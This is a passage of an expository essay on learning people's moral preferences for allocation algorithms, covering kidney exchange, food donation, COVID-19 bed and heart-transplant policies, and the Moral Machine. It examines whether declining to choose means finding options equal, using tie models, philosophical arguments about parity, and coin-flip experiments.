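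This does no harm in the example with three pairs, because the two matchings differ by one patient and any weights in the same order would give the same result. The sizes of the weights can matter when tied matchings differ by more than one patient. Suppose a pair can complete a three-way exchange either with pairs P and Q or with pairs R and S. The patients in P and Q are the first and last in the table, and those in R and S are the second and third. The Bradley-Terry scores favour P and Q by 1.003 to 0.339, but the evenly spaced weights favour R and S by 1.997 to 1.993. Both sets of weights rank the individual patients identically, and no respondent said which two patients should be chosen over the other two.

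Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not show that saving the top patient is more than four times as important as saving the second. But when they reran the simulations with the evenly spaced weights, the algorithm matched nearly the same proportion of each type of patient. Other weights that kept the same order also made little difference. The objection is therefore correct but has little practical effect on this system. It would matter much more if an exchange used the scores to decide whether one high-scoring patient should outweigh two others.

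A weakness of using the scores only to break ties is that only their order matters, so 0.036 beats 0.024 just as 1 beats 0.003. If respondents could not really decide between two types of patient, their forced answers would still put one slightly ahead, and the algorithm would then favour that type in every direct tie between the two.

Freedman and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and advise against using their weights in a real exchange. They would want patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff to help set the weights, with experts advising on matters such as the prognosis after skin cancer.

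### Letting models vote on food donations

Noothigattu and colleagues also point out that the kidney system involves no vote, since one model pools everyone's answers. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) instead built a separate model for each person. They worked with a US nonprofit whose volunteers take donated food to organisations that distribute it. For each donation, the service must choose among hundreds of organisations, and the closest may not need the food most.

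The people who helped design the new allocation method were donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the nonprofit's own staff. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024), which later used the resulting models in simulations, describes 18 of them, one per stakeholder. Each model scores an organisation using eight features:

- the travel time from the donor
- the organisation's size
- access to food in its neighbourhood
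- the neighbourhood's median income
- the neighbourhood's poverty rate
- the number of weeks since its last donation
- the number of donations it received in the past three months
- whether the donated food is of a common type.

*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) explains that when a donation arrives, each model ranks the organisations and Borda count combines the rankings. The method does not average the models beforehand, so a compromise choice can still win.

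*WeBuildAI* reports that participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs, and that the project made the allocation process fairer, improved how the food was distributed and helped to reveal inconsistencies in the nonprofit's own decisions. Confidence is a fairly weak test of a model, since people may recognise their general priorities in it without noticing where it goes wrong. The roughly 90% accuracy that Noothigattu and colleagues reported for food-donation voters is better evidence, though their models still got about one choice in ten wrong.

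A participant's model always produces a complete ranking of the organisations, even when the participant might have been unable to decide between some of them. It does not represent any doubts the participant had.

The project was closer to real use than the kidney study because its participants ran, supplied or relied on an actual service. Lee and colleagues present it as a case study showing that it is feasible to involve a community in this way, and what challenges arise.

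### Comparing policies for COVID-19 patients

A person choosing between two kidney patients does not see how the same priority would affect everyone else. In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) showed people the results of whole policies. Respondents imagined working in a hospital in May 2020 and helping to write guidelines for allocating scarce critical-care beds to COVID-19 patients.

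The researchers generated 25 policies at random, each of which gave patients a priority score based on their age and how long they had waited. Using British data from April to July 2020, they simulated what would have happened under each policy. Respondents saw the number of life-years saved, the overall survival rate and, for each of six age groups, the chances of survival and of getting a bed. The model also used two measures of inequality between age groups, which respondents did not see.

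The method assumes that a respondent's utility is a weighted sum of these results. It starts with every possible set of non-negative weights that add up to one, and each answer rules some of them out. For each candidate question, it computes which policy it would recommend after each possible answer, and how good that policy would be under the least favourable weights still possible. It then selects the question with the best worst case across answers.

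Respondents could say that they preferred either policy or were indifferent. The method treats "indifferent" as a report that the two utilities are nearly equal. In an invented example with only two results, a respondent puts weight w on survival and 1 − w on fairness. Policy A is 0.3 better than policy B on survival and 0.3 worse on fairness, so the utility gap is

0.3w − 0.3(1 − w) = 0.6w − 0.3

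Suppose the method allows for an error of 0.06 in the answer. If the respondent prefers A, the gap is at least −0.06, so w is at least 0.4. If the respondent is indifferent, the gap is between −0.06 and 0.06, so w is between 0.4 and 0.6. A preference for A therefore rules out 40% of the possible weights, while indifference rules out 80%.

The method can therefore learn more from an answer of "indifferent" than from a preference. That is sensible if the respondent means "equal", but if they mean "I don't know how to weigh survival against fairness", the method wrongly estimates that they give the two about the same weight and uses that estimate to choose the remaining questions.

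After discarding careless and repeated responses, Johnston and colleagues had 193 Mechanical Turk workers, about half of whom said they worked in healthcare. Each worker answered ten questions chosen by the method and ten chosen at random, with either set first. They then compared the policy recommended from one set of answers with the policy recommended from the other. Of the 155 who expressed a preference, 94 chose the policy based on the method's questions and 61 chose the one based on the random questions. This is a clear advantage over random questions, but it does not show that either recommended policy was the respondent's favourite among the 25.

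People said they were indifferent in only 9% of comparisons, and 54% of respondents never did. The average respondent finished the whole questionnaire in six and a half minutes, which left less than 20 seconds to compare each pair of policies on 14 results. Their answers may therefore not reflect firm views about nearly every pair.

Johnston and colleagues recommended a policy to each person separately and did not combine the recommendations into a collective choice. The study was hypothetical, and no hospital adopted any of the 25 policies because of it.

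### Comparing outcomes for heart transplants

The United States ranks patients for lung transplants by a weighted sum of attributes, and officials are considering a similar policy for hearts. Pairwise comparisons helped to set the weights for lungs. In exercises open to anyone, participants saw two attributes, such as blood type and distance, and decided which was more important if all else was equal. This comes close to asking people for their principles, which comparisons of particular cases were supposed to avoid.

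*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) argues that such questions confuse means with ends, and that asking which patient should come first does the same. Someone may want distance to count because a heart survives outside the body for less than four hours. That person ultimately cares whether the transplant works, and a computer is better placed to calculate how much distance should count towards that goal.

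In one study, participants compared two possible sets of results for the whole heart-transplant system. Each set had six numbers: the average life-years gained per donor heart, one-year survival among patients who did not get a transplant, the share of patients who got one within a year, the transplant rate for socio-economically disadvantaged patients, the rate for biologically disadvantaged patients, and the average distance a heart travelled. In a sample question, option B gains 0.7 more life-years per heart and prevents 692 deaths a year on the waiting list, but it results in 95 fewer transplants a year overall and 55 fewer for patients from disadvantaged communities.

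The algorithm selects questions in two phases. In the first, which lasts up to 30 questions, it tracks all the weights that fit the answers so far and finds a point near their middle. It then shows two outcomes that would be equally good for a person with those middle weights, so either answer eliminates many of the remaining weights. This is efficient, but it steers respondents towards choices they are likely to find difficult.

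If too much uncertainty remains, the second phase begins with millions of candidate outcomes, pictured as arrows of equal length pointing in different directions. A respondent's best candidate points in the same direction as their weights. The respondent compares a small sample of candidates until the algorithm can sort them. The algorithm then eliminates every other candidate that cannot be best given those answers, and repeats the process until it has found the direction of the weights to within a small error.

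The 26 people who finished came from academic communities, and 14 of them had doctorates. They needed about 40 comparisons on average. Another 22 people quit after an average of eight comparisons, and Zilberstein and colleagues removed them from the study. Their reasons are unknown, as are those of visitors who left the Moral Machine early. If they quit because the choices were too hard, the study excluded the people whose indecision mattered most.

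The researchers averaged the weights of those who finished, after rescaling everyone's weights to a common size so that erratic respondents did not lose influence as they do in the Moral Machine system. The average weight was 0.37 for life-years gained, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list, and only 0.04 for distance. These averages hide some disagreement. The weight on biologically disadvantaged patients averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so a few people must have cared about them far more than the rest did.

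The researchers used these averaged weights as the objective for a new allocation policy. For January to March 2019, a program calculated which patient should have received each heart, knowing in advance every donor and patient to come. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate those decisions without that knowledge and tested it in a simulation of the rest of the year.

| Simulated results, April to December 2019 | Current US policy | Most life-years first | Learned policy |
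|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| Transplant rate, socio-economically disadvantaged | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Transplant rate, biologically disadvantaged | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Average miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 |
| Share of the best possible utility | 66% | 92% | 95% |

Most of the rise from 66% to 95% that Zilberstein and colleagues emphasise doesn't depend on learning anyone's preferences. The policy in the middle column reaches 92% without using the survey, by giving each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain in life-years. The survey's contribution is mainly higher transplant rates for disadvantaged patients. The percentages measure success by the respondents' own averaged weights, which doesn't test whether these 26 people from academic communities chose the right goal. The survey-based policy has run only in simulation.

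To check the individual models, the researchers gave each respondent ten more comparisons, chosen at random. The models predicted 75.8% of the answers correctly overall, and 82.3% for the 13 people who had explained some of their choices in writing. Language models that read those explanations predicted at most 79.2% of the same 130 answers correctly, a difference of only four answers.

Respondents who did not want to pick an option could answer "too close to call", which the algorithm treats as meaning that the two outcomes have equal utility, within a small margin. Respondents gave this answer in 12 of the 260 test comparisons, and leaving those out raises the models' accuracy to 80%. Zilberstein and colleagues concede that "too close to call" may not mean exactly equal, and allow wider margins to account for this. A wider margin helps if the respondent sees a small difference between the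 outcomes, but it still leaves no accurate answer for someone who sees large differences in both directions, such as hundreds of lives on one side and fair access to transplants on the other, and cannot say which matters more.

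## Does being undecided mean finding the options equal?

Johnston et al. and Zilberstein et al. both took a refusal to choose as a sign that the two outcomes were about equally good. This interpretation fits some cases well, such as *Sophie's Choice*, which McElfresh et al. use as an example. A concentration-camp guard makes a mother choose which of her two children he will kill, and will kill both if she refuses. Any reason she has for saving one child applies equally to the other. Philosophers call this a symmetrical dilemma, and many accept flipping a coin as a reasonable response.

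People may be undecided, meaning they express no preference for either option, for reasons other than finding the options equal.

### Three premises

The assumption that people can always choose combines three premises. The first is completeness, which means that for every pair of options, a person either prefers one or finds them equal. The second, the closeness premise, is that people hesitate only when they find the options equal or nearly so. The third, the noise premise, is that when people have to choose, their answer is their underlying preference plus random error.

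These premises can fail separately. Someone who ranks all the patients but does not want to play God may hesitate even when they rank one patient far above another, which violates closeness but not completeness. Someone who hesitates only over nearly equal patients, and then always picks the younger one, violates only the noise premise.

The systems for cars, kidneys, food and hearts all require completeness because they give each option a single utility. The Moral Machine system and the kidney scores of Freedman and colleagues also depend on the noise premise, because their only data are forced answers. They do not use the closeness premise to interpret hesitation, since respondents had no way to report it. Johnston and colleagues do use it, as do Zilberstein and colleagues, because their respondents could decline to choose.

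Completeness can also be made true by definition. On a poster about their study, McElfresh and colleagues describe the usual assumption with three relations: a person prefers the first option, prefers the second, or has neither preference. Everyone's preferences are complete in this sense, because "neither" covers every other case. The real assumption is transitivity, which they extend to "neither", so someone with no preference between A and B, and none between B and C, must have none between A and C. This is obviously right if "neither" means "exactly equal", but much less obvious if it can mean "I don't know how to compare them".

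### Models that allow ties

Statisticians worked out decades ago how to add ties to the Bradley-Terry model. In the version that Rao and Kupper published in 1967, a respondent chooses a patient only if that patient feels better by more than a certain threshold, and otherwise declares a tie. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, gives the formulas, which use the strengths π and a number θ whose logarithm is the threshold:

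P(A) = π(A) / (π(A) + θπ(B))

P(B) = π(B) / (π(B) + θπ(A))

P(tie) = (θ² − 1)π(A)π(B) / [(π(A) + θπ(B))(π(B) + θπ(A))]

If θ is 1, the threshold is zero, ties never happen, and the model is Bradley-Terry again.

Davidson's model of 1970 has no threshold. It sets the three probabilities in the ratio

P(A) : P(B) : P(tie) = π(A) : π(B) : ν√(π(A)π(B))

where ν controls how common ties are. The square root may look arbitrary, but on the utility scale it has a simple meaning. With ν at 1, a tie behaves like a third option whose utility is halfway between the other two.

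Patients A and B from the kidney example had utilities of 1.0 and 0.6, so their strengths are 2.72 and 1.82. The utility halfway between them, 0.8, gives the tie a strength of 2.23. The three strengths add up to 6.77, and dividing each by this total gives the bottom row of the table. The middle row uses θ = 2, which makes ties as common as in Davidson's model when the patients have equal utilities.

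| Model | A | B | Tie | A's share if ties are left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 60% | 40% | – | 60% |
| Rao-Kupper, θ = 2 | 43% | 25% | 32% | 63% |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 40% | 27% | 33% | 60% |

The last column shows that the models differ once ties are left out, which matters for interpreting experiments. In Davidson's model, leaving out the ties gives exactly the Bradley-Terry probabilities (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019, *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*). In the Rao-Kupper model, leaving them out exaggerates A's lead, because the threshold removes a larger fraction of B's wins than of A's.

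In both models, ties are most likely when the options have equal utility. With ν at 1, the chance of a tie in Davidson's model is 33% for equal patients, 24% for a utility gap of 2 and 12% for a gap of 4. Only the utility gap matters, so identical patients tie exactly as often as patients whose large differences cancel out. The models let respondents decline to choose, but still assume that they do so because the options are close in utility.

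These models were not designed for moral dilemmas. Agresti (1992) points out that Rao and Kupper, Davidson, and another pair of statisticians with a similar model all illustrated their work with data from the same 1958 experiment on 30 secretaries. Even outside ethics, the closeness of two options' overall scores may not be enough to predict ties. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) fitted the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models to people's votes on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. The errors on ties exceeded 10%, but letting the tie parameter vary from pair to pair cut them about a hundredfold. Some pairs of chatbots seem to tie more often than others for reasons their overall scores do not capture.

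### Indifference thresholds

Methods that choose their questions as they go can also use a threshold. *Efficient pairwise preference elicitation allowing for indifference* (2017) presents a method that lets users declare indifference when the values of two options differ by no more than a personal threshold. People may not be able to say accurately which of two very similar options they prefer, and after a wrong answer the method may rule out the option they would have liked best.

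Indifference defined by a threshold is not transitive, even when the underlying utilities give an ordinary ranking. Suppose a respondent's utility falls by 0.02 for each year of a patient's age, and the threshold is 0.06. The respondent is indifferent between patients aged 50 and 52, and between patients aged 52 and 54, but prefers the patient aged 50 to the one aged 54.

### The small-improvement argument

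Philosophers have argued that one option can be neither better nor worse than another, nor equally good. Suppose a respondent cannot decide between patient A, who is 25, has one drink a week and has two young dependents, and patient B, who is 50, has eight drinks a week and has three dependents. Suppose also that patient A+ is exactly like A but does not drink. The respondent prefers A+ to A but still cannot decide between A+ and B, because one drink a week hardly bears on whether A's youth matters more than B's third dependent.

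The argument has four premises:

1. A is not better than B, and B is not better than A.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B.

If A and B were equally good, premises 2 and 4 would imply that A+ is better than B. This contradicts premise 3, so A and B are not equally good. Premise 1 already rules out either being better than the other, so none of the three usual relations holds between them.

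The philosopher Boot refers to versions of this argument by Joseph Raz in 1986 and Ruth Chang in 2002. Raz thought that A and B cannot be compared, and Boot agrees. Chang, in *The possibility of parity*, argued that they can be compared, but by a fourth relation, which she called being "on a par". Her paper starts from hard comparisons, such as a career in accounting against one in skydiving.

The terms in this debate are unsettled. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, says philosophers have used "incommensurable" for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". *Incommensurable Values*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls two things incomparable only if no positive relation of value holds between them, so things on a par would not count as incomparable. The dispute between Raz and Chang makes little difference to someone fitting a preference model, because a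 single utility for each patient can't represent either incomparability or parity.

### Vague, unknown or too close to see

The usual way to resist the argument is to question premises 1 and 3. "Better than" may be vague. Just as it may be neither clearly true nor clearly false that a man who has lost some of his hair is bald, it may be indeterminate whether A is better than B. Premise 1 would then be too strong, because an indeterminate claim is not simply false. Gustafsson (2013) argues that the small-improvement argument fails for this reason. John Broome goes further and holds that supposed cases of incomparability are only cases of indeterminacy about what is better. His argument depends on a disputed principle, to which Gustafsson offers a counterexample, so philosophers who appeal to indeterminacy disagree about how much it explains.

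Chang anticipated this kind of reply. Roughly, she thought that hard comparisons feel different from borderline cases and leave people perplexed in a way that borderline cases do not. Stipulating that a man with thinning hair counts as bald leaves nothing to puzzle over, but stipulating that A is better than B would not help a doctor who has to choose between them. Gustafsson rejects both points.

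It is also possible that one patient is better and the respondent does not know which. The respondent can report only "I can't tell whether A is better", which does not establish premise 1.

Thresholds provide a third reply, and this one can be tested. Suppose B is 0.05 better than A for some respondent, one drink fewer is worth 0.1, and the respondent's threshold is 0.06. The respondent can tell that A+ is better than A, since they differ by 0.1. But B is only 0.05 from each of them, so the respondent will not choose between B and either one. An ordinary ranking with a threshold therefore reproduces the whole pattern, but only for small improvements. If A and A+ are both within 0.06 of B, they cannot be more than 0.12 apart. Someone who remained undecided after an improvement worth 0.2 would need a larger threshold to fit the model, and the model would then also predict indecision in comparisons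 that they may find easy.

A survey could test whether indecision means equality by finding pairs of patients between whom a respondent declines to choose, then strengthening one patient's case step by step to see how long the respondent keeps declining. If the patients were exactly equal, the smallest improvement that the respondent cared about would lead them to choose the improved patient. Continued indecision would not show whether the comparison was vague, unknown or impossible, but a model that recorded "equal" would be wrong in all three cases, because it would predict that the respondent would choose the improved patient.

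### An experiment with coin flips

McElfresh and colleagues tested the idea that undecided people find the options equal in a different way. They showed two groups of Mechanical Turk workers the same 15 pairs of kidney patients. The 62 people in one group could give the kidney to either patient or "flip a coin", while the 60 in the other had to pick a patient. In every pair, the same patient got more votes than the other in both groups.

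| | Majority patient | Minority patient | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could flip a coin (62 people) | 581 | 74 | 275 |
| Had to choose (60 people) | 751 | 149 | – |

People who could flip a coin did so in 30% of their answers. The researchers considered two simple interpretations of those flips, each of which predicts how the group without that option should have voted.

One way is to discard the flips, assuming that the people who flipped would have divided like everyone else. The majority patients then have 581 of 655 votes, or 89%. But they received only 83% of the votes in the group that had to choose.

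The other prediction assumes that people flip a coin when they find the patients equal. If they had to choose, they would choose at random, so each flip should count as half a vote for each patient. That gives the majority patients 718.5 of 930 votes, or 77%, which is too low. The researchers rejected both predictions at the 1% significance level.

Some arithmetic shows why both fail. If 62 people had voted in the same proportions as the 60 who had to choose, they would have cast about 776 votes for the majority patients and 154 for the minority patients. The coin-flip group cast 195 fewer votes for the majority patients and 80 fewer for the minority patients. So if the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the 275 flips replaced votes that would have gone to the majority patient. The people who flipped were leaning towards one patient, but less heavily than those who chose.

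The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks because the test treats every answer as independent, although each person gave up to 15. Someone who clicks carelessly, or who cares about dependents much more than most people do, will vote for many minority patients. A correlation of 0.15 between one person's answers would be enough to raise both p-values above 0.05 under the usual correction for repeated answers.

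The results for single pairs avoid this problem, since each person answered each pair once. On the tenth pair, 35 of the 62 people flipped a coin. Counting the flips as half-votes gives the majority patient 64%, but in the other group that patient won by 54 votes to 6, or 90%. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even though this pair was the most extreme of 15. The evidence against discarding the flips is weaker. Discarding them overstates the majority patient's share on 13 of the 15 pairs, but often only slightly, and the results aren't independent because the same people answered every pair.

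### Could the patients still have been nearly equal?

McElfresh and colleagues summarise the result on their poster as "indecision ≠ indifference". The totals don't quite establish this, because the Rao-Kupper model also predicts that the share in a forced choice will lie between the other two. With the majority patient's strength set at 5.04 times the minority patient's, to match the forced votes, and θ set at 2.8, the model predicts 64% of answers for the majority patient, 7% for the minority patient and 29% coin flips. The group that could flip a coin gave 62%, 8% and 30%. So a threshold model, in which people flip only when the patients feel close, can fit the totals quite well.

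It does much worse on individual pairs. The table shows three of them.

| Pair | Votes when people had to choose | Votes when they could flip | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 to 18 | 40 to 13 | 9 |
| 10 | 54 to 6 | 22 to 5 | 35 |
| 12 | 54 to 6 | 51 to 3 | 8 |

Pair 10 produced more than four times as many flips as pair 12, although their forced votes were identical. If flips depended only on how close the patients were, these two pairs should have produced about the same number, and pair 4 should have produced the most, because its forced vote was the closest.

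McElfresh and colleagues describe a case that may explain this. Two patients are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When participants had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the patient who drank less, but when they could flip a coin, most did. Pair 10 is the only one of the 15 pairs on which more than half the participants flipped a coin, so it may well be a pair of this kind.

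These participants probably thought that one drink was no basis for deciding who gets a kidney, but used it when they had to choose because the patients did not differ in anything else. It would be strange to call that a hard dilemma. If they did think this, the closeness premise is right about them, since they flipped over a difference they considered small, but the noise premise is wrong. If a forced answer were a small preference plus substantial random error, a nearly equal pair would split the vote nearly evenly, and this pair split it 54 to 6. The Bradley-Terry model converts that split into a utility gap of log 9, or 2.2, which is more than five times the gap between patients A and B in the kidney example.

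Alternatively, the model may be right about the gap, and the closeness premise wrong, because participants were undecided despite a large difference between the patients. The experiment doesn't settle which premise fails, and the answer may differ between people. But a model that assumes both premises cannot explain why pairs 10 and 12 had the same forced votes and such different numbers of coin flips, unless the votes combine groups of people with different views. In pair 12, for instance, 54 people might have firmly favored one patient and 6 the other.

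McElfresh and colleagues suggest that collecting only forced choices is biased against people who drink more than average, such as the patient who has four drinks.

### Equal treatment by self-driving cars

Bigman and Gray found an even larger effect with self-driving cars. In their main study, 2,352 people from roughly representative samples in the United States and Britain answered eight questions, each about a single feature, on how such cars should be programmed. One group had to choose, for example, between cars that kill elderly people to save children and cars that do the reverse. The other group could also say that cars should treat the lives of both equally.

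People who had to choose answered much like participants in the Moral Machine, with 87.7% choosing to save women over men. When equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose to treat men and women equally. About 80% chose equal treatment for children and elderly people, and it was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more lives or fewer.

In a reply published alongside Bigman and Gray's comment, the Moral Machine team objected that the word "kill" appears in the first two answers but not in the third. An equally accurate third answer would be that the car should kill children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds far less attractive. Bigman and Gray had foreseen part of this objection. In a second study, with 843 Americans, the third answer was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Large majorities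 still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), though 53.1% now preferred to spare people obeying the law over people breaking it. The Moral Machine team calculated that the new wording had reduced support for equal treatment by between 16 and 27 percentage points on half of the questions. So the wording affects the results, but it cannot account for majorities of this size.

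The team also argued that visitors to the Moral Machine could have expressed a belief in equality through their choices. The two options in every dilemma differed in at least two respects, so a visitor who thought age irrelevant could have decided on something else, such as whether the car would have to swerve. If millions had done this, the data would have shown no preference for the young. That is a fair point about age, where the preference was strong, but it also shows why forced answers about one isolated feature are hard to interpret. Sparing women was one of the weaker preferences on the Moral Machine, where other features competed with gender, yet nearly nine in ten people chose women when Bigman and Gray gave them options that differed only in gender. The methods differ in other ways too, but as with the extra drink, a consideration that carries little weight seems to decide almost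 every answer when it stands alone.

The reply included new evidence from a page that visitors could open after their thirteen dilemmas. It had a slider for each feature, running for instance from a baby at one end to an elderly person at the other, and visitors could put the slider in the middle if the feature should not count. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the middle was the most common position for gender, fitness, passengers against pedestrians, and staying on course, but not for age, number of lives, humans against pets, or legal crossing. The slider answers clearly differed from the dilemma choices only on social status. Visitors had favoured characters of high status in the dilemmas but mostly asked for equal treatment on the sliders.

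However, each slider started at an estimate of the visitor's preference based on the choices they had just made, rather than in the middle, which may have drawn people towards their forced answers. The team repeated the analysis using only people who had moved the slider in question, but those people may still have left it closer to its starting point than if it had started in the middle. The visitors had also chosen to come to the site, whereas Bigman and Gray recruited samples meant to resemble two national populations. Age therefore remains in dispute, but on gender, fitness and status, both sides' data indicate that many people want cars to ignore the feature, even though their forced choices suggest a preference.

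### Indecision or a moral view?

Somebody who says that cars should treat men and women equally may be firmly committed to equal treatment rather than undecided. In a third study by Bigman and Gray, 993 people chose between allowing a car on the road that considers only features of the situation, such as the number of lives at stake, and allowing one that also considers age, gender and status. Of these people, 89.9% chose the first car. A pairwise comparison of policies can record this clear preference, but a comparison of two accident victims cannot, because every available answer breaks the rule that the respondent wants the car to follow.

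The Moral Machine left out the race of the victims. Bigman and Gray argue that if the site had made visitors choose between black and white victims, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars. A visitor who refused to answer such a question would not be confused about their preferences.

The coin flip in the kidney study is ambiguous in the same way. McElfresh and colleagues note that some participants may have flipped because they thought it was fair, and others to avoid a difficult decision or responsibility for it. The small-improvement test would not distinguish people who think both patients deserve an equal chance from people who cannot weigh youth against dependents, because both groups will keep flipping when one patient has one fewer drink a week.

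Someone who finds two patients equal and someone who thinks both deserve an equal chance would react differently if the hospital gave the kidney to patient A without flipping a coin. The first would have no complaint, because A was as good a choice as B, but the second would object that B never got a chance. For the second person, the coin flip is better than choosing either patient outright, so a model that records a tie between the patients leaves out the option that person prefers.

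## Other reasons for indecision, and the models built on them

Psychologists have studied indecision mainly in shoppers and students choosing between products, bets or flats. They usually let people postpone a choice or ask for more options, and vary the options to see when people do so. McElfresh and colleagues took a list of possible causes from this research, wrote formulas for most of them, and tested which formulas best predicted when people would flip a coin to choose between two kidney patients.

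### Similar options and conflicting reasons

The most familiar cause of indecision is similarity between the options. *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* (2015) reports that people are more likely to defer a decision when the options are close in attractiveness, and it also treats the decision's importance as a reason for deferral.

Another cause of indecision is conflict, which Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993) describe in *Reason-based choice* as having good reasons for and against each option, or competing reasons for different options. They point out that numbers are easy to compare, but conflicting reasons may be hard to reconcile.

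Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *Choice under Conflict*, tried to separate conflict from the value of the options. In one experiment, participants looked through a list of 12 gambles. Some then had a choice between a 65% chance of winning $15 and a 30% chance of winning $35. Others had a choice between the same 65% chance of $15 and a 65% chance of $14. Everyone could pay $1 to add another gamble, drawn at random from the list.

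Tversky and Shafir found that people were more likely to look for new options, or to delay, when conflict was high. If people simply took the gamble they valued most, the first group would have paid for another gamble no more often than the second. The first group's best gamble was at least as good, because both groups could have the 65% chance of $15 and the second group had nothing better. Tversky and Shafir also ran a version with student flats, one costing $290 a month and 25 minutes from campus, the other $350 and seven minutes away.

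The second group's gambles are worth nearly the same, so this group should have hesitated a lot if similarity were the only cause of indecision. Its choice was easy because one gamble was better in one respect and worse in none. The kidney patients who differed by a single drink also fit this description, yet most participants flipped a coin between them, so results about money may not apply to decisions about kidneys.

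Adding an option can create a conflict where there was none. UXmatters' *The Nature of Choice Sets and Their Affect on Decision Making* (2011) describes a study in which 66% of participants said they would buy a Sony CD player on sale for $99, and 34% said they would wait. In another version, participants could also buy an Aiwa player for $169. Tversky and Shafir report that adding options can make people more likely to put off a choice, even though the original option is still available. *Decision Conflict and Deferral in A Class of Logit Models* (2020) cites a similar experiment by Redelmeier and Shafir, in which some doctors who would have prescribed the only available drug prescribed nothing when they could choose between two.

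Conflicting reasons can also make the answer depend on the wording of the question. Shafir and colleagues report an experiment with 170 people about a custody case. One parent was average in every way. The other had a very close relationship with the child and a good income, but also had minor health problems and traveled a lot for work. 64% named the second parent when asked which parent should get custody, and 55% named the same parent when asked which should not. A model that gives each parent a single utility can't produce both majorities, because most people should name the parent with the higher utility in the first case and the other parent in the second.

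Later experiments have made the link between conflict and deferral much less certain. In *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*, Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson (2023) reexamined the published data and ran 40 replications with 26,703 participants in total. They concluded that the results cast doubt on the earlier findings, although Simonson had co-written the 1993 paper. Conflict may still lead people to put off some choices, but Tversky and Shafir's experiments are now weak grounds for building that effect into a model.

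### Bad options, good options and responsibility

People may also decline to choose because both options are bad. McElfresh and colleagues cite Zakay, who found in 1984 that people turn down a single option if it is too far from their ideal. Another possible cause is that both options are good, for which they cite Luce's 1998 finding that people facing two highly valued options often avoid deciding to manage negative emotions. However, Evangelidis and colleagues describe Luce's finding as one about difficult trade-offs, so it may instead be evidence for conflict as a cause of indecision. It is also among the effects they question.

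Shoppers who dislike both CD players can try another shop, but participants in the kidney survey can't reject both patients, because a coin flip still gives the kidney to one of them. Research on deferral is therefore a poor guide to how people use the coin flip when both options are bad. It may be a better guide when both are good, since choosing either patient means refusing someone the participant very much wants to help.

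Flipping a coin lets people avoid responsibility for a choice. McElfresh and colleagues cite Gangemi and Mancini, who found in 2013 that people in moral situations often do not want to "play god" and would rather somebody or something else took responsibility. Because this motive concerns the act of deciding rather than the patients, someone who has it might flip a coin for every pair, even when they think one patient clearly has the better claim.

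### Five models

McElfresh and colleagues modelled every cause on this list except responsibility. Each of their models gives a score to each of the three possible answers: patient A, patient B and the coin. The respondent feels each score plus a random error and gives the answer with the highest total. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, as in the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of choosing A is

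P(A) = e^S(A) / (e^S(A) + e^S(B) + e^S(coin))

and the chances of the other two answers have the same form. The models differ only in how they calculate the scores. In the table, λ is the respondent's personal threshold, and "gap" means the difference between the two utilities, ignoring its sign. The score for B is the same as the score for A with the patients exchanged.

| Model | People flip a coin when | Score for A | Score for the coin |
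|---|---|---|---|
| Min-δ | the utilities are close | u(A) − u(B) | λ |
| Max-δ | the utilities are far apart | u(A) − u(B) | 2 × gap − λ |
| Min-U | both utilities are low | u(A) | λ |
| Max-U | both utilities are high | u(A) | 2 × lower utility − λ |
| Dom | neither patient is better on every feature | A's smallest advantage on any feature | λ |

Max-δ describes people who flip a coin when one patient has a much higher utility than the other. McElfresh and colleagues call this counter-intuitive and include it for completeness.

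Dom, short for "dominance", is their model of conflict. It compares the patients one feature at a time, using what each feature contributes to utility. Patient A from the earlier example is ahead of patient B by 0.5 on age and 0.7 on drinks, and behind by 0.8 on dependents. A's smallest advantage is therefore −0.8, on dependents, and B's is −0.7, on drinks.

The next table applies the five models to these patients, whose utilities are 1.0 and 0.6, with a threshold of 0.5. The last column shows what happens if both utilities rise by 1.

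| Model | A | B | Coin | Coin, with both utilities 1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-δ | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Max-δ | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Min-U | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Max-U | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Dom | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

If Min-U or Max-U is right, coin flips could show whether a respondent thinks well or badly of both patients, which forced choices cannot. When both patients' utilities rise by 1, the chance of a flip rises from 0.31 to 0.55 under Max-U, because the respondent now has two strong candidates, and falls from 0.27 to 0.12 under Min-U. The zero point is still arbitrary, because raising the threshold by 1 as well would restore the original probabilities. The flips therefore show only how good the patients are relative to the respondent's threshold.

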